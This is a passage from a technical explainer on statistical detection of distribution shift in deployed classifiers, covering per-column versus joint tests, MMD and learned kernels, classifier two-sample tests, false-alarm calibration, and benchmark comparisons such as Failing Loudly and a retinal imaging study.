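Separate tests on each column need far fewer samples than a joint test when the data has many columns and only one changes, as when a sensor fails. The joint test is much better when a small change is spread over thousands of columns, as when the lighting in every photograph becomes slightly dimmer, because no single column changes enough to stand out. If the separate tests were KS tests instead of tests of means, they would need nearly twice as many samples in the one-column case. With 32 columns, the joint test would then need fewer samples for either kind of shift, but with 3,072, the separate tests would still need clearly fewer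 when only one column changes.

No better joint test can remove the trade-off. Ramdas and colleagues show that under these conditions, for normally distributed data, no test at the same significance level has a higher worst-case detection rate than the joint test across all directions in which the mean might move. Separate tests do better when the mean moves in a single column only because they do worse in other directions. A monitored system can have both kinds of fault, which may help explain why Rabanser and colleagues found that the two approaches performed about equally well over a mixture of shifts.

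Kernel tests can lose power as columns are added, and the size of the loss depends on how the simulated shift is designed. In one published experiment, every column's mean moved by the same amount, so each added column also added to the shift, and power hardly fell. In another, only one column moved, and power fell quickly. Reddi and colleagues think the design of simulations partly explains why some researchers believed that kernel tests do not suffer in high dimensions. They propose keeping the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how distinguishable two distributions are, constant as columns are added. With the divergence held constant, power fell in all their examples. A reader of a benchmark should therefore check whether noise was added to every pixel, since such a shift becomes easier to detect with more pixels.

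The other source of confusion was a theorem that the error in estimating MMD does not depend on the dimension D. The theorem is correct, but the true MMD shrinks as D grows. For normal distributions a fixed distance apart, with the median heuristic, MMD² falls roughly in proportion to 1/D, so a constant estimation error eventually exceeds it.

### Changes in correlation alone

Suppose a clinic records two blood measurements, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and with a correlation of 0.8 between them. Then a software fault pairs each patient's first measurement with another patient's second. Each column keeps the same distribution, but the correlation drops to zero. Separate tests on the two columns will raise an alarm only at their false alarm rate, at any sample size. A linear-kernel MMD test cannot detect the fault because it compares only the means, which have not changed, but MMD with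 a Gaussian kernel can detect it.

Rotating the data onto its principal components first also helps, because separate tests on the components can catch a change in correlation that separate tests on the original columns miss. Before the fault, the components are the sum and the difference of the two measurements, divided by √2, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2. After the fault, both variances are 1. If the data are normal, the KS gap between before and after is about 0.07 in the first component and 0.18 in the second. But an operator who keeps only the components with the most variance will discard the second one, where this change is easiest to detect.

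### Using a classifier as the test

The test statistic for the domain classifier from the previous section is its accuracy on the held-out data. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) uses equal numbers of reference and new inputs and takes the p-value from the binomial distribution.

If nothing has shifted, the classifier has a 50% chance of guessing each held-out input correctly. With 100 held-out inputs, a two-sided test at the 5% level needs 61 correct answers. The probability of a result at least that far from 50, in either direction, is 3.5%, compared with 5.7% for 60 correct. A one-sided test, which needs only 59 correct, is also reasonable because only accuracy above one half suggests that the classifier has found a difference.

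Lopez-Paz and Oquab derive the detection rate of the one-sided test. If the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε and there are m held-out inputs, the rate at the 5% level is about

Φ((ε√m − 0.82) / √(¼ − ε²))

If the classifier's true accuracy is 60%, the test detects the shift 64% of the time with 100 held-out inputs and 89% of the time with 200. If the true accuracy is 55%, the test needs about 850 held-out inputs to detect the shift 90% of the time. Training the classifier on more of the inputs would probably raise its accuracy, but would leave fewer for the test. Unlike a p-value, the accuracy also gives some idea of how large the shift is, since 55% means that the classifier can barely tell the two samples apart.

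Counting correct answers wastes information, because a guess made with 51% confidence counts as much as one made with 99%. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) lists the resulting loss of power as a disadvantage of these tests, alongside the data they lose to training. A better statistic uses the classifier's probabilities. If f(x) is the estimated probability that x comes from the new data, then

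q(x) / p(x) = f(x) / (1 − f(x)) × (number of reference inputs / number of new inputs)

The left side is the likelihood ratio. When both distributions are known, the most powerful test is the one based on this ratio. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses this relation to build a test that approximates the likelihood-ratio test. The approximation is better when the classifier estimates f more accurately.

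Reference inputs often far outnumber new ones, which makes the binomial test against one half invalid. With 10,000 reference inputs and 100 new ones, a classifier that calls everything "reference" is 99% accurate without having learned anything. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) recommends moving the classifier's cut-off so that errors on the two samples have equal weight. The test remains valid as long as the operator sets the cut-off without using the held-out data. Using only 100 of the reference inputs is simpler, but it gives up much of the advantage of having so many.

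### Learned kernels

Training a domain classifier can be seen as learning a rather crude kernel for MMD. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020) prove in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* that the distance of the classifier's accuracy from one half equals the MMD for a kernel that records only whether the classifier assigns both inputs to one chosen class.

Liu and colleagues learn a richer one:

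k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] g(x, y)

Here x and y are two inputs, φ is a neural network that extracts features, κ is a Gaussian kernel on those features, and g is a Gaussian kernel on the inputs. The small constant ε lets the test detect any difference, given enough data, even if the network learns nothing useful. Training maximises MMD²/σ₁, where σ₁ measures how much the estimate of MMD² varies from sample to sample when there is a shift. In large samples this ratio determines the detection rate.

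A fixed Gaussian kernel measures similarity by distance alone, in the same way everywhere. If two distributions have clusters in the same places but the clusters are stretched in different directions, a test using this kernel needs many samples to detect the difference. A learned kernel can weight directions differently in each region.

The most relevant experiment compared CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-10.1, a new set of photographs that other researchers had collected to match it. Classifiers are noticeably less accurate on the new set, but its creators had used a domain classifier and failed to find a difference between the two sets of images. Liu and colleagues trained each test on 1,000 images from each set and ran it on 1,031 more. The learned kernel detected the shift in 74% of trials, compared with 45% for a test based on a domain classifier's accuracy and 32% for MMD with a Gaussian kernel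 of optimised width.

The learned kernel's advantage varies with the data. On particle-collision data with only four columns, it detected 40% of shifts with 3,000 samples, compared with 38% for the optimised Gaussian kernel. In a simulation with ten columns, where only the covariance of one pair changed, it detected 66% with 4,000 samples, compared with 47% for the test based on the domain classifier's accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that part of the improvement over the accuracy test comes from using the classifier's scores. Averaged over four datasets, replacing the classifier's count of correct answers with the difference in its mean scores raised the detection rate from 55% to 66%, and the full learned kernel reached 76%.

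### The price of splitting the data, and ways to avoid it

A network trained to tell two samples apart also learns chance differences between them. If the operator tests on the same inputs, those differences count as evidence of a shift, and false alarms become more frequent. Liu and colleagues therefore train on one part of the data and run the permutation test on the other. Retraining the network after every shuffle would also be valid, but it would require hundreds of training runs for each window.

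Splitting the data between kernel training and testing hurts detection when windows are small. In large samples, the detection rate depends mainly on √n × MMD²/σ₁, where n is the number of inputs used for testing. If half the data go to training, n halves, so the learned kernel has to raise MMD²/σ₁ by about 41% to match a fixed kernel tested on all the data. According to the theory in Liu and colleagues, the best number of training inputs grows roughly as the total to the power of three-quarters, so the best share falls as the data grow. The theory doesn't supply the constant, so an operator can't use it to decide how to divide 500 inputs.

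Several kinds of test avoid the split. A permutation test remains valid if the kernel depends only on the pooled inputs and not on which sample each one came from, because shuffling leaves the pool unchanged. The median heuristic and an encoder pretrained on other data both meet this condition. An operator can also fix a list of kernels in advance, such as ten Gaussians of different widths, and compute MMD² for each on all the data. The operator then scales each value by its spread under shuffling and uses the largest as the test statistic. Repeating this calculation for every shuffle corrects for having chosen the largest of ten. This method uses every input in the test, but it can only select from the list, so it will miss shifts that none of the listed kernels detects well.

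A monitor can also train the kernel on an earlier window and use all of the current window for testing. This is valid if the windows are independent, but the kernel will be tuned to the shift in the earlier window, and the next shift may be of a different kind.

### Checking the false alarm rate

A formula for the p-value can be wrong for a particular dataset, so operators should check it on data with no shift. They repeatedly draw two non-overlapping samples from the reference data, in the sizes the detector will use. They run the whole detector on each pair, including the reduction and any correction, and count the alarms. Lopez-Paz and Oquab ran such a check on pairs of samples from the same normal distribution, with 25 to 10,000 inputs each and 100 repetitions per size. All the tests they compared kept to the 5% level, apart from random variation.

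A hundred runs reveal only large errors in a detector's false alarm rate. If the actual rate is 5%, the detector will usually raise between one and nine alarms, so 100 runs can't reliably distinguish 5% from 8%. With 1,000 runs, it will usually raise between 36 and 64 alarms, which narrows the range to 3.6–6.4%.

The operator can also use these runs to set the threshold. For 21 tabular datasets, Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt ran each detector on 100 random splits of the source data and used the 5% quantile of the p-values as the new significance level. For BBSDs on binary classifiers, the level rose from Bonferroni's 0.025 to 0.089 on average, which made the detector more sensitive without raising its false alarm rate above 5%.

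The duplicated test explains a rise to 0.05 at most. The rest probably comes from ties, because the KS formula gives p-values that are too large when many values are equal. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt used random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees and so often output the same few probabilities. They also report a related problem in samples of 10 to 100 inputs, where only a few different p-values are possible. But a threshold based on 100 runs is imprecise. Even if the runs were independent, its true false alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 9%.

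Splitting the reference data does not reveal whether they include inputs on which the deployed classifier trained. If they do, the classifier will be more confident on those inputs than on new ones, and BBSDs may raise an alarm when nothing has shifted. Both halves of the split contain these overconfident predictions, so comparing the halves does not reveal the problem. Rabanser and colleagues avoid it by fitting the reductions on training data and running the tests only on validation and test data.

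Random splits also remove any dependence between inputs that arrive together. A week of scans may include several from the same patient, so real weeks differ from each other more than random samples of the same size do. If the operator has data from past weeks when the model is known to have worked, comparing those weeks with the reference data gives a more realistic false alarm rate. That rate is per window, so a detector that runs every day with a 5% false alarm rate will raise a false alarm about once every 20 days.

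## Building a benchmark and comparing detectors on it

A benchmark for shift detectors is a set of trials in which the experimenter knows whether the data have shifted. Every detector compares the same windows with the same reference data, and the experimenter counts the alarms. The ranking depends heavily on which shifts the experimenter includes. A test on the classifier's outputs ranked first in one of the three large comparisons described below, but behind detectors that examine the inputs in the other two.

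### Setting up the trials

The experimenter needs a trained classifier and labelled data that it did not train on. After shuffling these data, the experimenter keeps one part as reference data, treats the rest as new data, and shifts only the new part. The steps are then:

1. Choose kinds of shift that the deployed model might meet, including some that probably leave its accuracy alone.
2. Vary the strength of each shift and, separately, the share of inputs it affects.
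3. Include windows with no shift.
4. Vary the number of inputs in a window.
5. Repeat every combination on new random draws.
6. Use the labels to measure the classifier's accuracy on each shifted set.

A benchmark needs separate settings for the strength of a shift and the share of inputs it changes, because the two affect a detector differently. Turning every photograph by a few degrees moves the whole distribution a little. If the shift instead turns one photograph in ten on its side, the rest of the window is unchanged. The KS gap cannot exceed the share of inputs that changed, here 0.1, so the test may miss this shift however far those photographs turn.

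The false alarm rate is the share of unshifted windows in which a detector raises an alarm. A detector set to a 15% false alarm rate will usually catch more real shifts than the same detector set to 5%, so for a fair comparison, every detector should first be set to the same rate. The shuffling also matters here because a published split may already contain a shift, as the official MNIST split does.

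With five repeats, a detection rate can only be a multiple of 20%. With 100 independent repeats, its standard error is at most five percentage points, and with 400 it is at most two and a half. Running all detectors on the same draws makes their comparison more precise.

The accuracy measurement should use the whole shifted set, not only the window that the detector receives. If a classifier gets 90 of 100 inputs right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 82% to 95%, which is too wide to show a loss of five points. With 10,000 inputs and the same accuracy, the interval extends only about 0.6 points on either side of 90%.

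### Synthetic shifts

The experimenter makes a synthetic shift by altering existing data, for example by adding noise or removing part of a class. The experimenter therefore has full control over the shift's strength and knows exactly what changed.

However, the alteration can leave traces that a real shift would not. Suppose a column records each customer's number of late payments, and 40% of customers have none. If the experimenter adds random noise to every value, about half of the zeros become positive. The share of values at or below zero falls from 40% to 20%, which is a KS gap of 0.20 no matter how weak the noise is. A domain classifier can detect the change even more easily, because the original values are all whole numbers and the noisy ones are not. A detector can therefore score well on such a shift even if it can't detect a real change in how customers pay.

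### Natural shifts: new hospitals and new photographs

To study natural shifts, the experimenter collects data from another place, time or source. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with such shifts, including wildlife photographs from new camera positions and product reviews by new customers. They intended the collection for training more robust models, but it is also suitable for testing detectors.

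One of the ten, Camelyon17, contains small image patches of lymph node tissue from five hospitals, and the classifier predicts whether a patch contains a tumour. It was 93.2% accurate on held-out patches from the hospitals that supplied its training data and 70.3% at a new hospital. Earlier work on similar data suggests that hospitals differ mainly in how they stain the slides. An experimenter cannot make this shift weaker or separate the effect of the stain from the effects of the patients and the scanner, and even thousands of windows from one new hospital are all examples of the same shift.

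Accuracy at the new hospital also varied between training runs that used the same data and method, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. The experimenter should therefore measure the accuracy of the classifier under test rather than rely on a published figure.

Koh and colleagues admitted a dataset to WILDS only if its shift substantially lowered performance, so a benchmark that takes all its shifts from WILDS cannot measure how often a detector raises an alarm on harmless ones. They also describe real shifts that they left out because performance hardly fell, including driving scenes from new locations, Amazon reviews from other product categories, and Yelp reviews from later years. An experimenter could use these as harmless cases.

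They also warn against measuring the effect of a shift by comparing accuracy on the old data with accuracy on the new, because the new data may be harder for any model. In their task of finding wheat heads in photographs of fields, for example, the plants in a new region may grow closer together. Where they can, they train a second model partly on data from the new setting and test both models on the same new data. In the wheat task, the second model scored 63.3% and the original 49.6%. This is the right comparison for judging a training method, but an operator needs to know whether the deployed model now makes more mistakes, whatever the reason. A benchmark of detectors should therefore use the difference between reference accuracy and new accuracy.

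CIFAR-10.1 contains a shift that its makers tried to avoid. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) tested whether years of tuning on the same test images had inflated the published accuracies. They collected about 2,000 new photographs by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. Both the original and the new images come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures filed under keywords. For each class, they took the 25 most common keywords in CIFAR-10 and matched their proportions. One researcher chose candidates, another removed unclear ones, and they discarded near-duplicates.

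Recht and colleagues tested 30 models, and all were less accurate on the new photographs, by 4 to 15 points. Standard networks fell from about 93% to 85%, and the best model fell from 97% to 93%. They attribute the drop to a small remaining shift. Tuning to the old test set does not seem to be the cause, because three models retrained on other random splits of the original data had accuracies close to the published ones, and the models with the highest published accuracy lost the fewest points on the new images.

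They illustrate how a small shift could do this with a model of two groups, easy images and hard ones. Suppose classifiers err ten times as often on hard images. If the share of hard images rises from 5% to 20%, the error rate grows by a factor of

(0.80 + 0.20 × 10) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 10) = 1.93

The errors nearly double although only 15% of the images have changed group. Under this simple model, every classifier's error rate would grow by the same factor. The measured factors ranged from about 1.7 to 3, so the model captures only part of what happened.

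A follow-up paper, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), reports accuracy drops of 3% to 15% on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11% to 14% on a new test set for ImageNet. The models ranked in almost the same order of accuracy on the new images as on the old. But the size of the drop depends on the model as well as the data, so a benchmark can't label a shift harmful without specifying the model.

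CIFAR-10.1 is also small. The version in *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) has 2,031 images, and Liu and colleagues used all of them in each of the ten repetitions of their learned-kernel experiment. Those repetitions show how the result varies with how the images are split into training and test sets, but not how it would vary with a newly collected set of images.

Roschewitz and colleagues resampled real data to change the mix of scanners or patients, which is a compromise between synthetic and natural shifts. The images are real and the strength of the shift is adjustable, but the method can only produce shifts in recorded attributes.

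### *Failing Loudly*: ten shifts on two image collections

*Failing Loudly*, which its authors presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2019, set the pattern for later comparisons. Rabanser and colleagues used MNIST and CIFAR-10 and simulated ten shifts:

- Gaussian noise at three strengths, with standard deviations of 1, 10 and 100;
- a mixture of rotation, displacement and zoom, also at three strengths;
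- adversarial images, in which small changes to the pixels push the classifier towards a wrong answer;
- a knock-out shift, which removes images of one class;
- a medium image shift combined with a knock-out;
- a medium image shift on a window that contains only one class.

Each shift affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. The new samples ranged from 10 to 10,000 images, and the researchers repeated every combination on five random splits, testing at the 5% level. These are the average detection rates over all ten shifts and both collections:

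| Detector | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBSDs, separate KS tests | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Untrained autoencoder, separate KS tests | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Raw pixels, separate KS tests | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Principal components, separate KS tests | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| BBSDh, chi-squared test | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Domain classifier | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
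| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | – |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.55 | – |
| BBSDs, MMD | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.50 | – |

BBSDs with separate KS tests had the highest average with 20 or more images. The researchers consider this good news for practitioners because anyone with a classifier that outputs class probabilities already has the detector. The domain classifier was weak with up to 100 images, which left it at most 50 new images to learn from, but it improved quickly with more.

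The choice of test mattered as much as the choice of representation. With 1,000 images, BBSDs detected 70% of shifts with KS tests but only 50% with MMD. A likely reason is that a KS test uses only the order of the values, while MMD uses the distances between them. If blur lowers a typical class probability from 0.999 to 0.99, the order of many values changes and the KS gap can be large. But the distance of 0.009 is tiny compared with the distance between two images that the classifier confidently puts in different classes.

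The averages conceal large differences between shifts:

| Shift | BBSDs with KS, 1,000 images | BBSDs with KS, 10,000 images | Untrained autoencoder with MMD, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small noise | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Medium noise | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Large noise | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Small image shift | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Medium image shift | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Large image shift | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
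| Adversarial images | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Knock-out | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Medium image shift and knock-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| One class only and medium image shift | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

BBSDs detected 97% of large image shifts with 1,000 images, but only 10% of small-noise cases with 10,000. The paper's text lists medium noise among both the easy and the hard shifts, but by these figures it is hard.

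### How much the 2019 ranking depends on its design

Each shift has 30 tests at each sample size, from two collections, three shares and five splits, so the 0.10 for small noise means three alarms. A detector with a 5% false alarm rate would raise at least three about one time in five with no shift at all, so these figures don't establish that BBSDs can detect small noise. There are only ten unshifted controls per sample size, from five splits of two collections. A detector with a true false alarm rate of 15% would raise no alarms in those ten tests about one time in five.

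BBSDs' lead also depends on which shifts the average includes. With 1,000 images, BBSDs is nine points ahead of MMD on the untrained autoencoder, and half of that lead comes from the adversarial images. An experimenter makes these by changing the pixels to increase the classifier's error as much as possible, so we would expect the classifier's outputs to reveal them. On the three noise shifts alone, MMD leads by 0.46 to 0.40. A benchmark with more kinds of noise and no adversarial images could have produced a different winner.

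A benchmark's detection rates also depend on the shares of affected images it tests. With 1,000 images, BBSDs detected 84% of shifts that affected every image, compared with 54% of those that affected one image in ten. For the knock-out shift, we can nearly predict the detection rate from the settings. Removing 10%, 50% or 100% of one class lowers its share of the window from 10% to 9.1%, 5.3% or zero. If the classifier is accurate, the KS gaps in that class's probability are about 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. With 10,000 images on each side and ten classes, the gap must exceed 0.024 for the test to detect a shift. Two of the three settings meet this threshold, so the detection rate should be about two-thirds, and the measured rate is 0.70. With 1,000 images the threshold is 0.077, which only the largest gap exceeds, and the measured rate is 0.40. The same detector would have had much higher detection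 rates if the settings had been 60%, 80% and 100%.

At 10,000 images, KS tests on the untrained autoencoder nearly match BBSDs, scoring 0.77 against 0.79. The researchers ran MMD on at most 1,000 images, so we don't know how it would have done at 10,000. One anonymous conference reviewer of Rabanser and colleagues' paper found it odd to average over MNIST and CIFAR-10 and wanted a comparison with methods other than two-sample tests. Another pointed out that the study covers only images.

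BBSDs also has an advantage on small images from ten evenly represented classes, because the classifier is accurate and ten class probabilities describe the images well. The next section covers the paper's attempt to distinguish harmful from harmless shifts.

### Tables of data

Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt repeated the comparison on 21 tabular datasets with 5 to 370 columns. For each dataset, they trained a random forest on 1,000 rows and drew reference and new samples of up to 2,000 rows from the rest. They simulated ten types of shift with 19 settings in all and repeated each setting five times.

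Two types of shift changed the class proportions, two added Gaussian noise to some columns, and two were adversarial. The other four imitated selection bias, in which some rows are more likely than others to enter the sample. One of these kept the half of the rows closest to the smallest class.

They used the unusual rule of counting a shift as detected if the average p-value of the five runs was below the significance level. At the 5% level, a single p-value of 0.3 therefore prevents a detection, even if the other four are almost zero. If nothing has shifted and the runs are independent, the average falls below 0.05 less than once in 100,000 trials. The rule is much stricter than one test at the 5% level, so the results are not directly comparable with those of 2019.

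The study's main measure is the share of correct decisions, with one unshifted case for every ten types of shift. A detector that never raises an alarm therefore scores 0.09.

| Detector | 10 rows | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBSDs | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| KS test on each column | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Domain classifier | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
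| BBSDs and column tests together, adapted level | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Here BBSDs did worse than simply testing every column. Again the average depends on the mix of shifts, as the detection rates with 1,000 rows show:

| Shift | BBSDs | KS test on each column | Domain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove part of the largest class | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Small Gaussian noise | 0.74 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
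| Keep rows close to the smallest class | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Drop rows far from the average row | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

BBSDs did better than the column tests on changes in class proportions, which Lipton and colleagues designed it to detect, but clearly worse on selection bias. Over all ten types of shift, the column tests' detection rate was about 19 points higher than that of BBSDs. Without the four selection-bias types, the difference was 7 points.

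A domain classifier detected small noise in tables every time, whereas small noise in images was almost undetectable in the 2019 results. The problem with synthetic noise described above may partly explain the difference, since many tables contain whole numbers and repeated values. Tables also have far fewer columns than photographs have pixels, so testing each column separately requires a milder correction for multiple tests. In addition, a random forest can learn to tell two samples apart with fewer examples than a deep network needs.

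The best detector overall was an ensemble that ran BBSDs and the column tests together, with a Bonferroni correction and the dataset-specific significance levels from the previous section. It was especially good at detecting one of the adversarial shifts, where it scored 0.98, compared with 0.72 for BBSDs and 0.77 for the column tests. However, the single detectors in the table above used ordinary significance levels, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of combining detectors from that of adapting the level. In a separate comparison of ranks, adapting the level also improved the single detectors.

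Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt also tested how BBSDs depends on the quality of its classifier by replacing some of the classifier's predictions with random labels. With the original predictions, the classifiers were 87% accurate on average, and BBSDs detected 95% of medium noise shifts with 1,000 rows. It still detected 88% when random labels lowered average accuracy to 63%, but only 10% when accuracy fell to 44%. When the shift removed part of the largest class, BBSDs detected 28% of cases with the original predictions, and this had already dropped to 5% at 63% accuracy. A benchmark that includes BBSDs should therefore report its classifier's accuracy, and an operator with a weak classifier should not expect the published detection rates.

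### Photographs of the retina

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, used 130,486 photographs of the retina from patients in California. Their classifier graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. They created shifts by restricting the new sample to patients with other eye diseases, patients of one ethnicity, women, or images of merely adequate quality. The reference data also contained images of each of these kinds, so looking for unusual individual images would have been of little use.

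They compared BBSDs, a domain classifier and a version of the learned kernel of Liu and colleagues. Their domain classifier uses the difference in average score between the two samples and not a count of correct guesses. These are the detection rates after training on 1,000 images from each side:

| Shift | Domain classifier, 50 test images | 100 | 500 | Learned kernel, 50 test images | 100 | 500 |
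|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other eye diseases | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Ethnicity | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Image quality | 0.47 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Only women | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The domain classifier did best overall, and all three methods had false alarm rates close to 5%. Human experts can't tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, and only the domain classifier detected the change in the share of women. It needed 30,000 training images to detect the change in 79% of trials with 500 test images.

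These sample sizes include only the test images, so a result for "100 images" after training on 1,000 uses 1,100 new images. *Failing Loudly*, by contrast, counts all of the new images, including the half used to train the domain classifier. BBSDs needs no training on new data, and in the retinal study it detected the shift towards patients with other eye diseases every time with 100 new images in total. If an operator receives 100 images a week, BBSDs would detect this shift in the first week, while the operator would still be collecting training data for the domain classifier. The domain classifier compares better if the operator can train it once and reuse it, but it may then miss a later shift of another kind.

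The learned kernel did worse here than in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, where it beat domain classifiers. Koch and colleagues suspect that this is because researchers know more about training ordinary classifiers. They also changed the method by dropping the term for how much MMD varies from sample to sample from the training objective, and by shrinking the images from 512 to 96 pixels across to save memory. To check the effect of shrinking the images, they tested the domain classifier on the smaller images too. It still did much better than the kernel on image quality, at 0.98 to 0.42 with 500 test images, but the kernel did better on ethnicity, at 1.00 to 0.89.

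How a detector is built can matter as much as its type. In one experiment, replacing a domain classifier's 50-layer network with one of four convolutional layers lowered its detection rate for shifts in image quality from 0.96 to 0.13 with 200 test images. Someone who benchmarked only the small network would wrongly conclude that domain classifiers cannot detect this shift.

The study also reports the disease classifier's accuracy for most groups, and the results show why the last step in setting up a benchmark is needed. Accuracy over the five grades of disease was 87% for all patients and 88% for women, so the shift that took 30,000 training images to detect would not have lowered average accuracy. For patients with other eye diseases, accuracy was only 84%, but the classifier found 82% of the cases that needed referral to a specialist, compared with 66% among all patients. Whether that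 shift is harmful depends on which of the two measures the operator cares about.

### Where the later studies agree with the first

The retinal study confirms that, at least on images, a domain classifier needs many new inputs to be competitive with other detectors. In *Failing Loudly*, its detection rate rose from 0.21 with 100 images to 0.67 with 10,000. In the retinal study, it did well after training on 500 to 1,000 images. On tabular data, it already matched the column tests at 100 rows.

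The tabular study also found that a classifier's outputs are useful for detecting changes in class proportions, as the theory behind BBSD predicts. In all three studies, detection rates rose with the strength of the shift. In the retinal study, photographs too poor to interpret, which were absent from the reference data, were much easier to detect than an increase in the share of mediocre ones. BBSDs needed only about 50 of the uninterpretable photographs.

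The later studies do not support the 2019 finding that BBSDs is the best detector overall. Its success depended on shifts that altered the classifier's outputs, and the later studies included more shifts that mostly altered the inputs. An operator who knows which shifts are likely should therefore compare detectors on those shifts instead of on the average.

The window size can matter more than the choice of detector. With windows of 100 new inputs, even the best detector in the 2019 study and the best ensemble in the tabular study each found slightly less than half of the shifts on average.

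## How often an alarm means lost accuracy

When a detector raises an alarm, the probability that the model has become less accurate depends on how often the detector notices shifts, how often the deployed model encounters harmful shifts, and how often the detector reacts to harmless ones. The detection rate measures only the first of these, so an operator cannot use it alone to judge how likely it is that the model has lost accuracy.

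### Scoring a detector as a predictor of harm

To score a detector this way, the experimenter first fixes a tolerance, such as five points of accuracy. A window is harmful if labels show that the model's accuracy has fallen by more than the tolerance, and harmless otherwise. Harmless windows therefore include those with no shift at all. The experimenter then runs the detector and reports the share of harmful windows that it flags, h, and the share of harmless windows that it flags, f. If a share π of all windows are harmful, the share of alarms that mean harm, or precision, is

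precision = πh / (πh + (1 − π)f)

Suppose 20% of windows are harmful, and the detector flags 90% of those and 60% of the harmless ones. Out of 100 windows, it flags 18 of the 20 harmful ones and 48 of the 80 harmless ones, so only 18 of the 66 flagged windows, or 27%, are harmful. An alarm therefore raises the probability of harm only from 20% to 27%. The absence of an alarm is more informative, because it lowers the probability to 6% (2 of 34 windows).

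The table gives the precision of a detector that flags 90% of harmful windows:

| Share of windows that are harmful | Flags 60% of harmless windows | Flags 30% | Flags 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 14% | 49% |
| 20% | 27% | 43% | 82% |
| 50% | 60% | 75% | 95% |

The 5% significance level limits alarms only in windows with no shift, so testing at that level does not put a detector in the last column. If 65% of the harmless windows contain a real but harmless shift, and the detector catches 90% of those shifts too, it will flag about 60% of the harmless windows. Collecting more data doesn't help either, because a detector that caught every shift would flag all 20 harmful windows and about 53 harmless ones, and its precision would still be 27%. A stricter significance level helps only if harmful shifts tend to have smaller p-values than harmless ones, and in cases A and B of the first section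 the opposite was true.

The rates in this example are plausible. In the experiment by Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, the test on class probabilities raised alarms in 86% of harmful windows and 53% of harmless ones. If 20% of windows were harmful, its precision would be 29%. This figure is only a rough guide, since the rates come from twelve shifts and the harmful and harmless windows contain different types of data.

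A benchmark should report h and f separately, because precision depends on how many harmful windows the experimenter includes. Nearly any detector would have high precision on a benchmark with hardly any harmless windows. An operator can estimate π only from past windows whose labels have since arrived, and the estimate is unreliable when those windows are small. With 100 inputs per window and a true accuracy of 90%, about 4% of unchanged windows will show a loss of more than five points by chance.

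The example also assumes that the detector flags 90% of harmful shifts, which is impossible if many of them change only the labels. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) compares detectors on data streams with several kinds of drift. The two that work without labels did reasonably well when the features changed but poorly when the labels changed. Suppose the inputs have not changed in half of the 20 harmful windows, so the detector flags only 5% of those. It then flags 9.5 harmful windows on average, and its precision falls to 17%, below the 20% of all windows that are harmful. Of the windows without an alarm, 25% are harmful, so lost accuracy would be less likely in a window with an alarm than in one without.

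### Shifts that detectors caught and the model survived

Many shifts do no harm. Suppose a bank's model approves applicants with incomes above a certain level, and its wealthiest customers become wealthier. The income column shifts, but the model was already right to approve these customers and still is. In *Interpretable Model Drift Detection*, Panda, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) describe the general case, in which inputs lie far from the model's decision boundary on the correct side. They remark, without measuring it, that earlier detectors of covariate shift are known to produce many false positives for this reason. They instead define drift as any change in the model's risk, which is its average loss, so even a tiny loss of accuracy or an improvement counts as drift.

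Rabanser and colleagues found two clear cases of a detectable but harmless shift, one in the official split of MNIST and the other in COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects from many angles. For COIL-100, they took the reference images from angles between 0° and 175° and the new images from 180° to 355°. Their tests detected a clear difference between the reference and new images, but none when they shuffled images from all angles together. The classifier was as accurate on the new angles as before, so they concluded that an operator could safely deploy it despite this shift. By contrast, when they rotated, moved and enlarged MNIST digits, accuracy fell further as the share of altered images grew.

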